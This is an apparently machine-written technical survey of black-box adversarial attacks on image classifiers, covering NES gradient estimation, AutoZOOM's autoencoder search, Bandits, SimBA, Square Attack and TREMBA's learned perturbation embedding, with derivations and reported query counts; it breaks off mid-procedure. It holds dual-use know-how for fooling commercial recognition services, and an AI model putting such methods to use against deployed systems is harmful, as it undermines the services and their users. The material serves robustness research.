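# Black-box adversarial attacks that search a learned embedding of perturbations, and whether semantic perturbations transfer better than noise-like ones

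## Attacking a classifier through its outputs, and why the number of dimensions matters

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a trained model give a wrong answer. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the example of a panda photograph that a neural network labels correctly. Adding faint noise leaves the photograph looking the same to a person, but the network then labels it a wombat. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described this effect in image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They produced such an image for every sample they tried, on every network they studied.

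An attacker who has a copy of the network can compute a perturbation directly. An attacker facing a commercial image-recognition service usually cannot, because they can only submit pictures and see the answers. In this black-box setting, the attacker has to search for a perturbation, and the attack's efficiency is measured by the number of pictures submitted, called queries. The search can run over the pixels themselves or over an embedding, a much shorter list of numbers that a trained network called a decoder expands into a full-size perturbation. AutoZOOM takes its decoder from a network trained to compress and rebuild images, while TREMBA trains one to fool a classifier that the attacker does have a copy of. Huang and Zhang (2019) introduced TREMBA in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-Based Embedding* and credited its low query counts to "high level semantic patterns"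 in its perturbations, which they expected to work across networks better than noise-like ones.

### Goals, budgets and access

We represent an image as a vector x of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. A 224×224 colour image has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. The classifier F returns one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that F misclassifies x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if F predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if F predicts a specific wrong class chosen in advance, called the target class. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of these experiments, has 1,000 classes, so targeted attacks are much harder.

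The perturbation δ also has to stay small. Papers usually limit the largest change to any one pixel value to ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. On ImageNet, Huang and Zhang set ε = 0.03125, which is about 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. Other papers limit the Euclidean length of δ (the ℓ2 norm), which lets an attacker concentrate most of the change in a few pixels. Success rates under the two limits are not directly comparable.

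The difficulty of the attack depends heavily on what the classifier returns for each query. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports targeted attacks at ε = 0.05 on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, under three levels of access. With the probabilities of all classes, the attacks succeeded on 99.2% of images, at a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top class and its probability, success fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624. With the top label alone, success was still 90%, but the median was 2.7 million queries, more than 200 times as many as with all the probabilities. Attacks that use these probabilities are called score-based, and both AutoZOOM and TREMBA are of this kind. One commercial service examined in the paper charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries.

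### Transfer, and why it is not enough

An attacker can find a perturbation that fools a black box without querying it. The attacker computes a perturbation that fools a network whose parameters are known, the source model, and then submits the perturbed input to the network under attack, the victim model. Many papers call these the surrogate and the target network. If the perturbation also fools the victim, it transfers.

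Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer between networks in the same paper that introduced them. They found this surprising, since the exact shape of a minimal perturbation might be expected to depend on the training run. They trained several small networks on the MNIST handwritten digits and tested each one on adversarial examples made for the others. Examples made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused 20.3% errors on a similar network with layers of 100 units. In the other direction the figure was only 6.6%, so transfer is partial and can be stronger in one direction, even between similar networks. Random Gaussian noise of greater size caused no errors on either network, so the strength of the perturbation alone does not explain transfer. A relatively large fraction of examples also fooled networks trained on a separate half of the training images.

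Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) argue in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy* that adversarial examples transfer because different architectures trained on similar problems learn to respond to similar features, and so share weaknesses at the same inputs. This similarity often seems to be enough to make the target model misclassify an image. Getting the image classified as one chosen class out of a thousand requires closer agreement between the two models, and plain transfer does badly at it. In an earlier attack on the Clarifai service, which Ilyas and colleagues cite as a comparison, only 18% of the targeted examples transferred, even though the attackers had built them on several source models at once.

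Score-based attacks, by contrast, reach the chosen class almost every time but need thousands of queries, largely because they start without information about which direction to search. A source model can supply a direction, and queries to the victim can correct it where the two models differ. Huang and Zhang call this combination natural, and Lord and colleagues call the two approaches complementary. Lord and colleagues also argue that the field overestimates how often transfer fails. They say a direction taken from the source model usually helps against the victim, and the attacker only needs a way to notice the exceptions and try something else. A simpler use of the source model might therefore work as well as TREMBA, in which case less of TREMBA's success should be credited to how its perturbations look.

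### Estimating a gradient from scores

Most score-based attacks imitate what an attacker would do with full access to the model. The attacker defines a loss L(x) that is lower the closer the attack is to succeeding. For an untargeted attack, this could be the correct class's score minus the highest other score, which becomes negative when the attack succeeds. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. With full access, the attacker computes ∇L, moves the image a small step in the opposite direction, clips the result to within ε of the original, and repeats. In the black-box setting, querying the victim gives the attacker L at any chosen image, but not ∇L.

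The obvious way to estimate a gradient from a classifier's outputs is to nudge one pixel value at a time, up and down, and record the difference in output. Ilyas and colleagues point out that this takes 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries for a single gradient on the 299×299 images that Inception-v3 accepts. They instead used natural evolution strategies (NES), which nudge all the pixels at once in random directions.

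The derivation begins by replacing L with a blurred version of itself, the average loss over a small Gaussian cloud around x:

L_σ(x) = E[L(x + σu)], where u is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers.

Write θ = x + σu for a point in the cloud and π(θ|x) for its probability density. The average is then the integral of L(θ) π(θ|x) over all θ. When x moves, only the density changes, so the gradient is the integral of L(θ) ∇π(θ|x). This still contains no derivative of L, which is the point of the blurring. The identity ∇π = π ∇log π turns the integral back into an average that the attacker can sample:

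∇L_σ(x) = E[L(θ) ∇log π(θ|x)].

For a Gaussian cloud, log π is −‖θ − x‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to x is (θ − x)/σ² = u/σ. Hence

∇L_σ(x) = (1/σ) E[L(x + σu) u].

The recipe is to draw random directions, ask for the loss a short way along each, and average the directions with the losses as weights. Ilyas and colleagues draw the directions in opposite pairs, which gives

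ĝ = (1/(2nσ)) Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ, summed over n directions.

A first-order expansion shows why the pairs help. Near x, the loss is roughly L(x) + σ ∇L·u. The constant L(x) contains no information about direction, but it can be far larger than the second term. The unpaired formula removes this constant only on average, while the paired formula cancels it exactly, leaving the average of (∇L·u)u. The expected value of that average is ∇L, because E[uuᵀ] is the identity matrix. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) also uses this step to motivate two-point estimates in general.

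Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries for each estimate, with σ = 0.001, and moved each pixel in the direction of the estimate's sign. The median targeted attack therefore took about 231 estimates, which together used about 2% of the queries needed to compute one gradient pixel by pixel.

### What each extra dimension costs

Using random directions does not remove the dependence on the number of dimensions, d. After T steps of a gradient-free method, the standard bound on the remaining error is O(√(d/T)), and *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) gives this rate as the reason for searching a smaller space. For convex problems, where the error is the distance of the loss from its minimum, Duchi and colleagues proved that two-point methods converge at a rate worse by a factor of at most √d than methods that use the true gradient, and that no method based on such paired values can do much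 better in general. Neural networks are not convex. For non-convex losses, *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) lists the same √d/√T rate for a basic method, but the error there is the squared length of the gradient, so the bound guarantees only that the search approaches a point where the loss is flat.

To hold √(d/T) fixed, T has to grow in proportion to d. Taken literally, this means a space with a hundredth of the dimensions needs a hundredth of the steps. Using more directions per step gives better estimates and so reduces the number of steps, but the bound on total queries stays the same, as *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) shows for smooth convex functions.

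These are worst-case guarantees about convergence, though, and an attack does not need to converge. It succeeds as soon as the label changes, and a poor gradient can be enough for that. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) kept the true gradient's signs for a random 20% of the pixel values and gave the rest random signs, about half of which were right by chance. One step in the resulting direction, at ε = 0.05, fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. Dimension is also only one of several influences on the query count, which varies widely between images. In a demonstration by Liu and colleagues, an NES-type untargeted attack needed 430 queries for a photograph of a fly and 22,110 for one of a brambling.

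### A worked example, and the catch in it

An idealised calculation shows what searching a smaller space can and cannot do. Suppose the loss is exactly linear near x, with gradient g, so that measuring along any random direction u gives the exact slope g·u. A natural measure of how good an estimate from b directions is, is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and g, because a step of fixed Euclidean length lowers the loss in proportion to that cosine. With a cosine of 1, the step would lower the loss as much as one using the true gradient.

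The estimate is ĝ = (1/b) Σ (g·uᵢ)uᵢ. Along g its expected length is ‖g‖, as it should be. But each of the other d − 1 perpendicular directions picks up random error with variance ‖g‖²/b. The errors add up to a squared length of about ‖g‖²d/b, which for an image dwarfs the signal. The cosine is therefore close to

√(b/(d + b)).

With d = 150,528 and b = 20, this is 0.0115, so a step achieves a little over 1% of what a step along the true gradient would. Cheng and colleagues derive nearly the same result for perpendicular directions, an expected squared cosine of b/d.

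Now restrict the search to a flat subspace of k = 1,568 dimensions, one ninety-sixth of d. The same formula gives √(20/1,588), or about 0.11. For the same 20 directions the estimate looks ten times better. But queries inside the subspace respond only to the part of g that lies inside it, and 0.11 is the cosine with that part. Let ρ be the length of that part divided by the length of g. The cosine with the full gradient is then

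ρ √(b/(k + b)).

For a random subspace, ρ is about √(k/d), here 0.10, and multiplying it by 0.11 gives a cosine of 0.0115 again. The size of the random subspace makes little difference as long as b is much smaller than k, because k cancels in √(k/d) · √(b/k), leaving roughly √(b/d). The attacker estimates the part of the gradient inside the subspace more accurately, but that part has only about a tenth of the full gradient's length.

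The random subspace is slightly worse than no subspace. Even unlimited queries inside it cannot raise the cosine above 0.10, a limit that pixel search does not have. It also requires larger perturbations. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved for linear classifiers that the shortest fooling perturbation within a random k-dimensional subspace is about √(d/k) times as long as the shortest one overall, and extended the result to networks whose decision boundaries curve little. For k = 1,568 that is nearly ten times as long. They add that ten times a tiny perturbation may still be invisible, so a random subspace still contains attacks, but they may be larger than a fixed ε allows.

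Searching a subspace helps if it holds more of the gradient than expected by chance. If ρ = 0.5 at the same k, the cosine rises to 0.056, and pixel search would need about 475 directions per estimate, not 20, to match it. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) does essentially this analysis for attacks that see only labels, and reports ρ = 0.5 with a sixteenth of the dimensions. By its formula, that should double the cosine. The reported increase, from 0.02 to around 0.06, is larger than that, but the direction of the effect is clear.

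So a smaller space helps only if it contains useful directions. The calculation is a simplification, since real losses curve, decoders produce curved surfaces rather than flat subspaces, and an attack's budget may limit the change to each pixel rather than the Euclidean length of the step. Ilyas and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in *Prior Convictions*. They proved that NES is nearly equivalent to least-squares estimation, which is the best available method when the gradient is "truly arbitrary" and unknown, so doing better requires knowing something about the gradient beforehand.

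One such piece of knowledge, which needs no training, is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values. An attacker can therefore treat each square tile of pixels as one and still find roughly the right direction. Ilyas and colleagues added tiling to an untargeted attack that already reused its previous gradient estimates. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this cut the mean number of queries from 1,214 to 703 on the images where plain NES succeeded within 10,000 queries, and the failure rate over all images from 11.6% to 4.6%. Tiling uses only the smoothness of gradients. AutoZOOM and TREMBA use learned decoders in the hope that data can supply better directions, but they differ in which data they use.

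## AutoZOOM: searching the code of an image autoencoder

### The attack it builds on

AutoZOOM is a modification of an earlier attack, ZOO (for "zeroth order optimization"), which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) published in *ZOO*. ZOO has no fixed perturbation budget. It looks for an image x near the original x₀ that minimises

‖x − x₀‖₂² + c·f(x).

The first term penalises large perturbations. The second measures how far a targeted attack is from succeeding. In it, f(x) is the highest log-probability among the other classes minus the log-probability of the target class, or zero once the target class is the most probable. The constant c balances the two terms. Chen and colleagues found the logarithm essential, because a well-trained network often gives one class almost all the probability.

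ZOO lowers this sum by picking 128 pixel values at random, measuring the slope along each one with a query on either side, and then moving those values. Each iteration uses 256 queries. ADAM, a standard optimiser, sets the size of each move. It keeps a running average of each coordinate's slope and divides it by the slope's typical size, so a coordinate whose slope keeps the same sign moves by about the learning rate each time, whether the slope is steep or shallow.

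ZOO could already search a smaller space. Chen and colleagues replaced the perturbation with D(y), where y is a shorter vector and D is any map that turns it into a full-size perturbation. In their ImageNet experiments, y was a 32×32 colour picture, and D enlarged it to 299×299 by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new pixels with weighted averages of their nearest neighbours. With 1,500 iterations (384,000 queries) per image, the untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 photographs.

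They used one of the failures, a photograph of a bagel, to test a hard targeted attack, with "grand piano" as the target class. They started in the 32×32 space, enlarged it to 64×64 and later to 128×128, and first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual enlargement, the attack had not succeeded after 20,000 iterations. For this image, the small space seems to have been too limited and the large one too slow to search from the start.

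### One random direction instead of 128 pixels

Tu and colleagues kept ZOO's objective and changed two things: how the attack estimates the gradient, and which decoder it can use. Their estimator measures the slope along a random direction u of length 1:

g = b · [f(x + βu) − f(x)]/β · u.

Here f is the whole objective, β is a small step and b is a scaling factor. The attacker can average g over q directions, which takes q + 1 queries because f(x) is the same for all of them. This is close to the NES estimate, except that it evaluates f on only one side of x in each direction.

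Their Theorem 1 bounds the mean squared error of the averaged estimate ḡ:

E‖ḡ − ∇f‖² ≤ 4·η(b)·‖∇f‖² + ((2q + 1)/q)·b²β²L², with η(b) = b²/d² + b²/(dq) + (b − d)²/d².

L limits how fast the gradient can change from point to point. A small β makes the last term negligible, which leaves η(b). The first two parts of η(b) grow with b, while the third shrinks as b approaches d, where the estimate has the right length on average. Setting the derivative to zero gives b = dq/(2q + d), which is close to q when q is much smaller than d, so Tu and colleagues set b = q.

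With this choice η(b) is about 1 in any dimension, but the bound is weak. The theorem only guarantees a squared error below about four times ‖∇f‖², which is the squared error an attacker would get by guessing a gradient of zero without making any queries. The dimension drops out because b = q shrinks the estimate, on average, to q/d of the true gradient. This reduces the squared error without improving the direction, and an attack depends mainly on the direction. In these experiments b should hardly matter, since ADAM divides out any constant factor.

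The theorem is more useful as an argument for keeping q small, because even with unlimited directions the best value of η(b) only falls to one half. AutoZOOM therefore works in two stages. Until the first success it uses q = 1, so each iteration takes two queries. After that it can switch to a larger q and use the more accurate estimates to shrink the perturbation while keeping the target class as the top prediction. On ImageNet, the gain from this refinement levelled off at q = 4. On the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 (32×32 colour photographs in ten classes), using q = 1 throughout gave perturbations about as small as ZOO's.

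The attack also adjusts the balance between its two goals. At regular intervals, it multiplies the weight on misclassification by ten if it has not yet succeeded, and halves that weight if it has.

### The two decoders

AutoZOOM submits images of the form

x = x₀ + D(δ′),

where δ′ is the code and D is the decoder. The random directions and ADAM's steps are all in the space of codes. On ImageNet the code has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which is 1.15% of the 268,203 in the input to Inception-v3. On CIFAR-10 it has 192 numbers (6.25%), and on MNIST 196 (25%).

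One version, BiLIN, uses the same bilinear enlargement as ZOO. The other, AE, uses the decoder, the second half of an autoencoder, which is a network trained to compress images and rebuild them. Training needs no labels or queries to the victim, and the same decoder can be reused for any number of attacks. For CIFAR-10, Tu and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 9,900 of the test images and kept the rest for the attacks. For ImageNet, they used about 9,000 photographs from ten classes and took the attacked images and target classes from the same ten, so the decoder had been trained on photographs of every target class.

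They expected this to help because they thought a successful perturbation contains a faint pattern shaped like the target class, which they call its "shadow". A decoder trained to produce natural images should be able to produce such shadows easily. They cite Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, for the shadows, but one example in that paper points the other way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The most damaging perturbation under an ℓ∞ limit can be calculated exactly for such a model, and at ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They note that a person would not readily connect this perturbation with 3s or 7s. Deep networks may behave differently, but the example shows that a highly effective perturbation need not look like either class.

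The autoencoder is also trained without reference to a classifier. It learns which patterns are common in photographs, whereas the attack needs patterns that change a classifier's scores, and these may be rare in photographs or absent from them. The decoder is further limited by its design. For ImageNet, it has three layers of 3×3 filters with enlargement steps between them, so each output pixel depends on only a few neighbouring cells of the code. It can learn how colours and edges usually continue from one cell to the next, but shapes as large as the outline of an animal have to come from the code that the search finds.

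### What each change contributed

Tu and colleagues attacked 50 correctly classified images from each dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they targeted all nine wrong classes for each image, and on ImageNet they chose target classes at random. They also ran ZOO with the autoencoder's decoder, so the results cover both estimators with both decoders. The table gives the mean number of queries to the first success. All runs started with the same weight on misclassification.

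| Attack | Slopes measured along | Decoder | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Success on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | single coordinates | bilinear | 13,325 | 10,015 | 2,226,405 | 76% |
| ZOO+AE | single coordinates | autoencoder | 12,102 | 4,893 | 1,588,920 | 92% |
| AutoZOOM-BiLIN | random directions | bilinear | 612 | 624 | 14,229 | 100% |
| AutoZOOM-AE | random directions | autoencoder | 510 | 259 | 13,525 | 100% |

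Most of the improvement over ZOO comes from the estimator. ZOO and AutoZOOM-BiLIN searched spaces of the same size and used the same kind of enlargement, and the published code, *Autozoom Attack*, has a single size setting for both. Yet ZOO needed 156 times as many queries on ImageNet. The paper measures its saving of at least 93% against ZOO, so that figure is little evidence of how much a smaller space or a learned decoder helps.

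Both methods learn one slope for every two queries, so the estimator seems to make such a difference because of how far each method moves per query. On ImageNet, ZOO averaged about 8,700 iterations to reach its first success and AutoZOOM-BiLIN about 7,100, but a ZOO iteration uses 256 queries and an AutoZOOM iteration only two.

To estimate the size of the effect, suppose the loss is linear, with gradient g in a space of k dimensions, and both methods use ADAM with learning rate r. For every two queries, ZOO moves one coordinate by about r in the right direction, which lowers the loss by r times the size of that coordinate's slope, typically about 0.8‖g‖/√k. With the same number of queries, AutoZOOM moves all k coordinates. Most of that movement is noise, but the part along the gradient lowers the loss by about r‖g‖. AutoZOOM should therefore be faster by a factor of roughly 1.25√k, which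 is 17 on CIFAR-10 and 69 on ImageNet. The measured factors were 16 and 156.

The calculation assumes that both methods use the same learning rate, as they did in these experiments, so a larger rate might have helped ZOO considerably. The noisy movement also increases distortion. At the first success on ImageNet, AutoZOOM-BiLIN's mean distortion was about three times ZOO's.

To test the effect of the smaller space, Tu and colleagues ran AutoZOOM directly on the pixels, with no decoder. On ImageNet this version did not succeed within 200,000 queries, about fifteen times what AutoZOOM-AE needed. This is strong evidence that a smaller space helps AutoZOOM, but pixel search can still work in other attacks. The NES attack described earlier searched all the pixels when attacking the same network and reached its target classes in a median of 11,550 queries, though under a different kind of limit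 on the perturbation.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM-AE needed only 35–40% fewer queries than pixel search. If queries scaled in proportion to dimensions, the savings would have been 75% on MNIST and about 94% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figures imply that pixel search took between 400 and 430 queries, fewer than the 624 that AutoZOOM-BiLIN took. An 8×8 grid with bilinear enlargement therefore seems to have been worse than no reduction, presumably because it left out too many useful directions.

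The remaining difference, between AE and BiLIN, is the effect of learning. In Tu and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the learned decoder needed 5% fewer queries to reach a first success and 1% fewer (14,915 against 15,064) to bring the distortion below a fixed level. They used 50 images and reported no measure of spread, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. If the decoder were supplying features of the target class, ImageNet should have shown a clear benefit, because the autoencoder had trained on photographs of the same classes.

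The learned decoder helped most on CIFAR-10, where it cut queries to first success by 58%. Scale may explain part of this saving. The AE perturbations were about a quarter larger at first success, which could happen if the learned decoder turned the same step in the code into a bigger change in the image. At the starting weight used in the table, AutoZOOM-AE needed more queries than BiLIN to reach the fixed distortion level, 991 against 835. At a starting weight ten times smaller, it needed far fewer, 346 against 1,006, so scale is probably not the whole explanation. Scale may also explain part of the result for ZOO on ImageNet, where the learned decoder saved 29% of the queries but made the mean distortion at first success four times as large.

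Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the gain from the autoencoder can be marginal. They recommend BiLIN, which needs no training, for testing the robustness of models. Their experiments imposed no hard limit on the perturbation, unlike the tests in which Huang and Zhang later compared AutoZOOM with TREMBA.

### Search spaces that need no training

If bilinear enlargement does almost as well as a trained decoder on ImageNet, both may work simply because they produce smooth perturbations. Other attacks that build in smoothness by hand support this explanation.

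The tiled attack from *Prior Convictions*, usually known as Bandits, keeps a guess of the gradient with one value per colour for each tile of 6×6 pixels, which divides the number of dimensions by 36. In each round it shifts the guess slightly in a random direction and in the opposite one, queries the victim for both, and adjusts the guess towards the better of the two. It then moves the image along the guess and carries the guess over to the next round. Carrying it over works because the gradient changes slowly during an attack. Ilyas and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between the gradients at successive steps.

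Under an ℓ2 limit, tiling saved even more queries than under the ℓ∞ budget described earlier. On the images where NES succeeded, NES needed 2,938 queries on average. Carrying the guess over reduced this to 2,421, and adding tiles reduced it to 999. The overall failure rate fell from 34.4% to 30.4% and then to 15.5%. On the VGG16 network, however, the full attack failed more often than NES (17.2% against 11.6%), although Ilyas and colleagues had tuned its settings only for Inception-v3.

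SimBA, which Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, searches without estimating a gradient. It picks a random direction from a fixed set of perpendicular directions and adds a small step along it. If the correct class's probability falls, it keeps the change. If not, it tries the opposite step, and if that fails too, it moves on to another direction. It never uses the same direction twice, so after T steps of length s the perturbation is at most s√T long.

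In the basic version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. In SimBA-DCT, the directions are cosine waves across the image, starting with the lowest eighth of the frequencies, which are the smoothest patterns. On a ResNet-50 network, Guo and colleagues found that a step one way or the other lowered the correct class's probability for 98% of low-frequency wave directions and 73% of single-pixel directions. Over 1,000 images, the waves cut the median number of queries from 944 to 582 for untargeted attacks, and from 7,038 to 4,854 for targeted ones.

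As with the bagel, restricting the search to a small space speeds up most attacks but makes a few fail. About 2.5% of the targeted SimBA-DCT attacks failed after 60,000 queries, while pixel-by-pixel SimBA succeeded on every image. SimBA-DCT also used more queries on average for targeted attacks, 8,824 against SimBA's 7,899, even though its median was much lower. Guo and colleagues suggest choosing the range of frequencies separately for each image. They also list AutoZOOM's 13,525 queries beside their own results, but that figure is for Inception-v3, which they found noticeably harder to attack than ResNet-50.

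In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) later compared Bandits and SimBA-DCT, allowing each untargeted attack up to 10,000 queries and a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to 5. SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of images on Inception-v3 and 12.7% on ResNet-50, while Bandits failed on 9.8% and 6.8%. Their own method, which also needs no training, failed on 7.1% and 0.7%. Its ℓ∞ version repeatedly recolours a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if the loss falls.

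Andriushchenko and colleagues isolated the effect of the square shape by changing the same number of pixels at each step, either scattered over the image or gathered into a square, with everything else the same. On ResNet-50, at ε = 0.05, the attack needed 339 queries on average with scattered pixels and 73 with squares. They attribute this difference to the small filters with which these networks process an image. A filter responds most strongly when the perturbation covers its whole field of view, and a square completely covers more of these fields than any other shape with the same number of pixels. The squares have random positions and colours, so this advantage comes from spatial structure alone, without any recognisable feature of a class.

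## TREMBA: learning an embedding of perturbations from a source model and searching it

TREMBA (for "transferable embedding based black-box attack") trains its decoder against classifiers that the attacker has full access to, whereas AutoZOOM learns its decoder from photographs alone. Other researchers had already trained networks to produce adversarial perturbations. Huang and Zhang added a short code in the middle of such a network, then queried the victim model to search for a code whose perturbation fools it.

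### Earlier networks that produce perturbations

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network g to turn any image x into an adversarial one in a single pass. For a target class t, training minimises

β·L₂(g(x), x) + L₂(f(g(x)), r(f(x), t)).

L₂ measures Euclidean distance, f(x) is the classifier's list of class probabilities, and β balances the two terms. The first term keeps the new image close to the old one. The second moves the classifier's output towards r(f(x), t). This is the original output with the target class raised to 1.5 times the highest probability and all the probabilities then rescaled to sum to one. The correct class should then rank second, which discourages larger changes than the attack needs. Baluja and Fischer trained a separate network for each of the ten MNIST digits.

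These networks transferred badly. In one test, they produced the target digit 82.5% of the time on the classifier they had trained against, but only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time on four other classifiers. One of the four differed from the original only in its random starting weights, yet the success rate there was just 15.7%. According to a review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), transfer improves if the network trains against several classifiers at once.

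Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell perturbed images from real ones. Their generator, AdvGAN, learns to fool both the discriminator and the classifier, and is penalized for perturbations longer than a chosen length. To attack a black box, they first train a copy of the victim classifier on the victim's outputs, and then train the generator against the copy. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 10.3% of images when the copy was trained only on the victim's outputs for ordinary images, and on 78.5% when they also queried the victim on the generator's latest images and kept updating the copy.

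Huang and Zhang object that this approach needs many queries for every new victim. But once the generator is trained, it needs no more queries, so the approach might still suit an attacker with one victim and a very large number of images.

*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed and colleagues, 2018) belongs to the same family. *Perturbation Towards Easy Samples Improves Targeted Adversarial Transferability* (Gao, Qi and colleagues, 2023) groups it with other generators that work on images outside their training set. These early generators were designed to produce a perturbation directly from an image. If that perturbation fails on a new victim model, the attacker can retrain the generator but has no short code to adjust.

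### Training the encoder and decoder

TREMBA's generator has two halves. The encoder E compresses the image x into the embedding z, and the decoder D expands z into an array with one number for each pixel value. The perturbation is

δ = ε·tanh(D(z)), with z = E(x).

For a targeted attack on class t, training minimises the following loss over the training images:

L_target = max( maxⱼ≠ₜ F_s(x + δ)ⱼ − F_s(x + δ)ₜ , −κ ).

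F_s is the source model, and F_s(·)ⱼ is its score for class j before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The difference inside the brackets is the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score. It is positive while the attack fails and negative once it succeeds. For an untargeted attack, the corresponding difference is F_s(x + δ)_y − maxⱼ≠ᵧ F_s(x + δ)ⱼ, where y is the correct class.

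The loss reaches its floor of −κ once the target class's raw score leads every other class's by κ, and the image then no longer influences training. Xiao and colleagues used the same kind of loss with κ = 0, so this part of AdvGAN's training has no effect on an image once the target class comes first. Huang and Zhang set κ = 200. A difference between two raw scores is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so the target class would have to be e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷, times as probable as any other class for the loss to reach its floor. Few images, if any, are likely to reach that lead, so in practice widening the lead keeps lowering the loss on every image.

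A large margin should help with transfer, because a perturbation that barely crosses the source model's decision boundary can easily fail to cross the victim's, which lies in a slightly different place. Huang and Zhang cite Carlini and Wagner's finding that larger margins transfer better, and they report that all large values of κ worked well for TREMBA.

The tanh function enforces the perturbation budget by keeping its output between −1 and 1, so no pixel value can change by more than ε, whatever the code. TREMBA therefore doesn't need projection, the clipping step that keeps pixel search within the budget. The attacker still has to keep the pixel values of x + δ between 0 and 1. Baluja and Fischer also ended their networks with tanh, but used it to keep the finished image's pixel values valid. They controlled the size of the change only through the penalty in the loss.

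Because ε is a separate factor, an attacker can change the budget without training a new generator. Huang and Zhang reused a generator trained at ε = 0.03125 for attacks at 0.02 and 0.04, and it still outperformed the methods they compared it with.

The loss does not reward a perturbation for resembling the target class or looking natural. If fish scales appear in TREMBA's perturbations, it is because they lower the loss on the source models or because a network with this architecture produces such patterns easily.

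### Training data and source models

For the ImageNet experiments, Huang and Zhang randomly split the 50,000 validation images, using 49,000 to train the generator and 1,000 for the attacks. The attacker in these tests therefore has many images of the same kind as those under attack.

The source model was an ensemble of VGG16, ResNet18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet. The victims were VGG19 and ResNet34, which are deeper versions of networks in the ensemble, and DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2, which have different designs. Huang and Zhang also tried ensembles of two and three networks and found that TREMBA transferred better with more source networks.

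Training ran for 500 passes through the images. The learning rate started at 0.01 and halved every 50 passes. In the instructions published with their code, Huang and Zhang call for two graphics cards, or four when the source model is adversarially trained. Training happens before the attack and uses no queries to the victim.

An untargeted attack needs only one generator, but a targeted attack needs one for each target class, because the target class t is fixed in the loss and is not an input to the generator. Huang and Zhang released generators for six ImageNet classes: tench (a fish), dipper, American chameleon, night snake, ruffed grouse and black swan. Most of these animals have the scales or feathers that Huang and Zhang point out in the perturbations.

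### The size of the embedding

Huang and Zhang list the layers of each network, which is enough to work out the length of z. The ImageNet encoder has eight convolutional layers and four pooling steps. The pooling steps each halve the width and height, reducing them from 224 to 14. The last convolutional layer has eight channels, so z has 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 numbers. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), who ran the published TREMBA code to compare it with their own attack, give the same length in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*.

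The same calculation for the other datasets, assuming as before that the convolutional layers leave the width and height unchanged, gives these sizes:

| Dataset | Numbers in the image | Halvings | Channels | Numbers in TREMBA's code | Share of the image | Numbers in AutoZOOM's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 2 | 2 | 98 | 12.5% | 196 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2 | 8 | 512 | 16.7% | 192 |
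| ImageNet | 150,528 | 4 | 8 | 1,568 | 1.0% | 3,072 |

Huang and Zhang compared TREMBA with AutoZOOM on CIFAR-10, using AutoZOOM's original architecture, and TREMBA needed far fewer queries. A shorter latent code cannot explain that result, because TREMBA's code is more than two and a half times as long as AutoZOOM's.

The ImageNet decoder has four enlarging layers that reverse the encoder's four halvings, with further 3×3 filters between them. Through these layers, a single position in the 14×14 grid can affect a patch of up to 91×91 pixels, about 40% of the picture's width. Neighbouring patches overlap heavily. The patches are therefore large enough for the decoder to learn features such as a stretch of scales or an eye, but the arrangement of features across the whole picture still has to come from the code.

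### Searching the embedding

The search begins at z₀ = E(x), the code that the encoder assigns to the image. The attacker expands this code into a perturbation, adds it to the image and submits the result. This first query is an ordinary transfer attack, and if it succeeds, the search ends there.

Otherwise, the attacker improves the code with NES. One iteration uses b = 20 samples:

1. The attacker draws twenty codes ν₁, …, ν₂₀ from a Gaussian cloud around the current code z, with standard deviation σ in every direction.
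2. The decoder turns each code into a perturbation. This happens on the attacker's own computer and costs no queries.
3. The attacker adds each perturbation to x and submits the twenty images to the victim.
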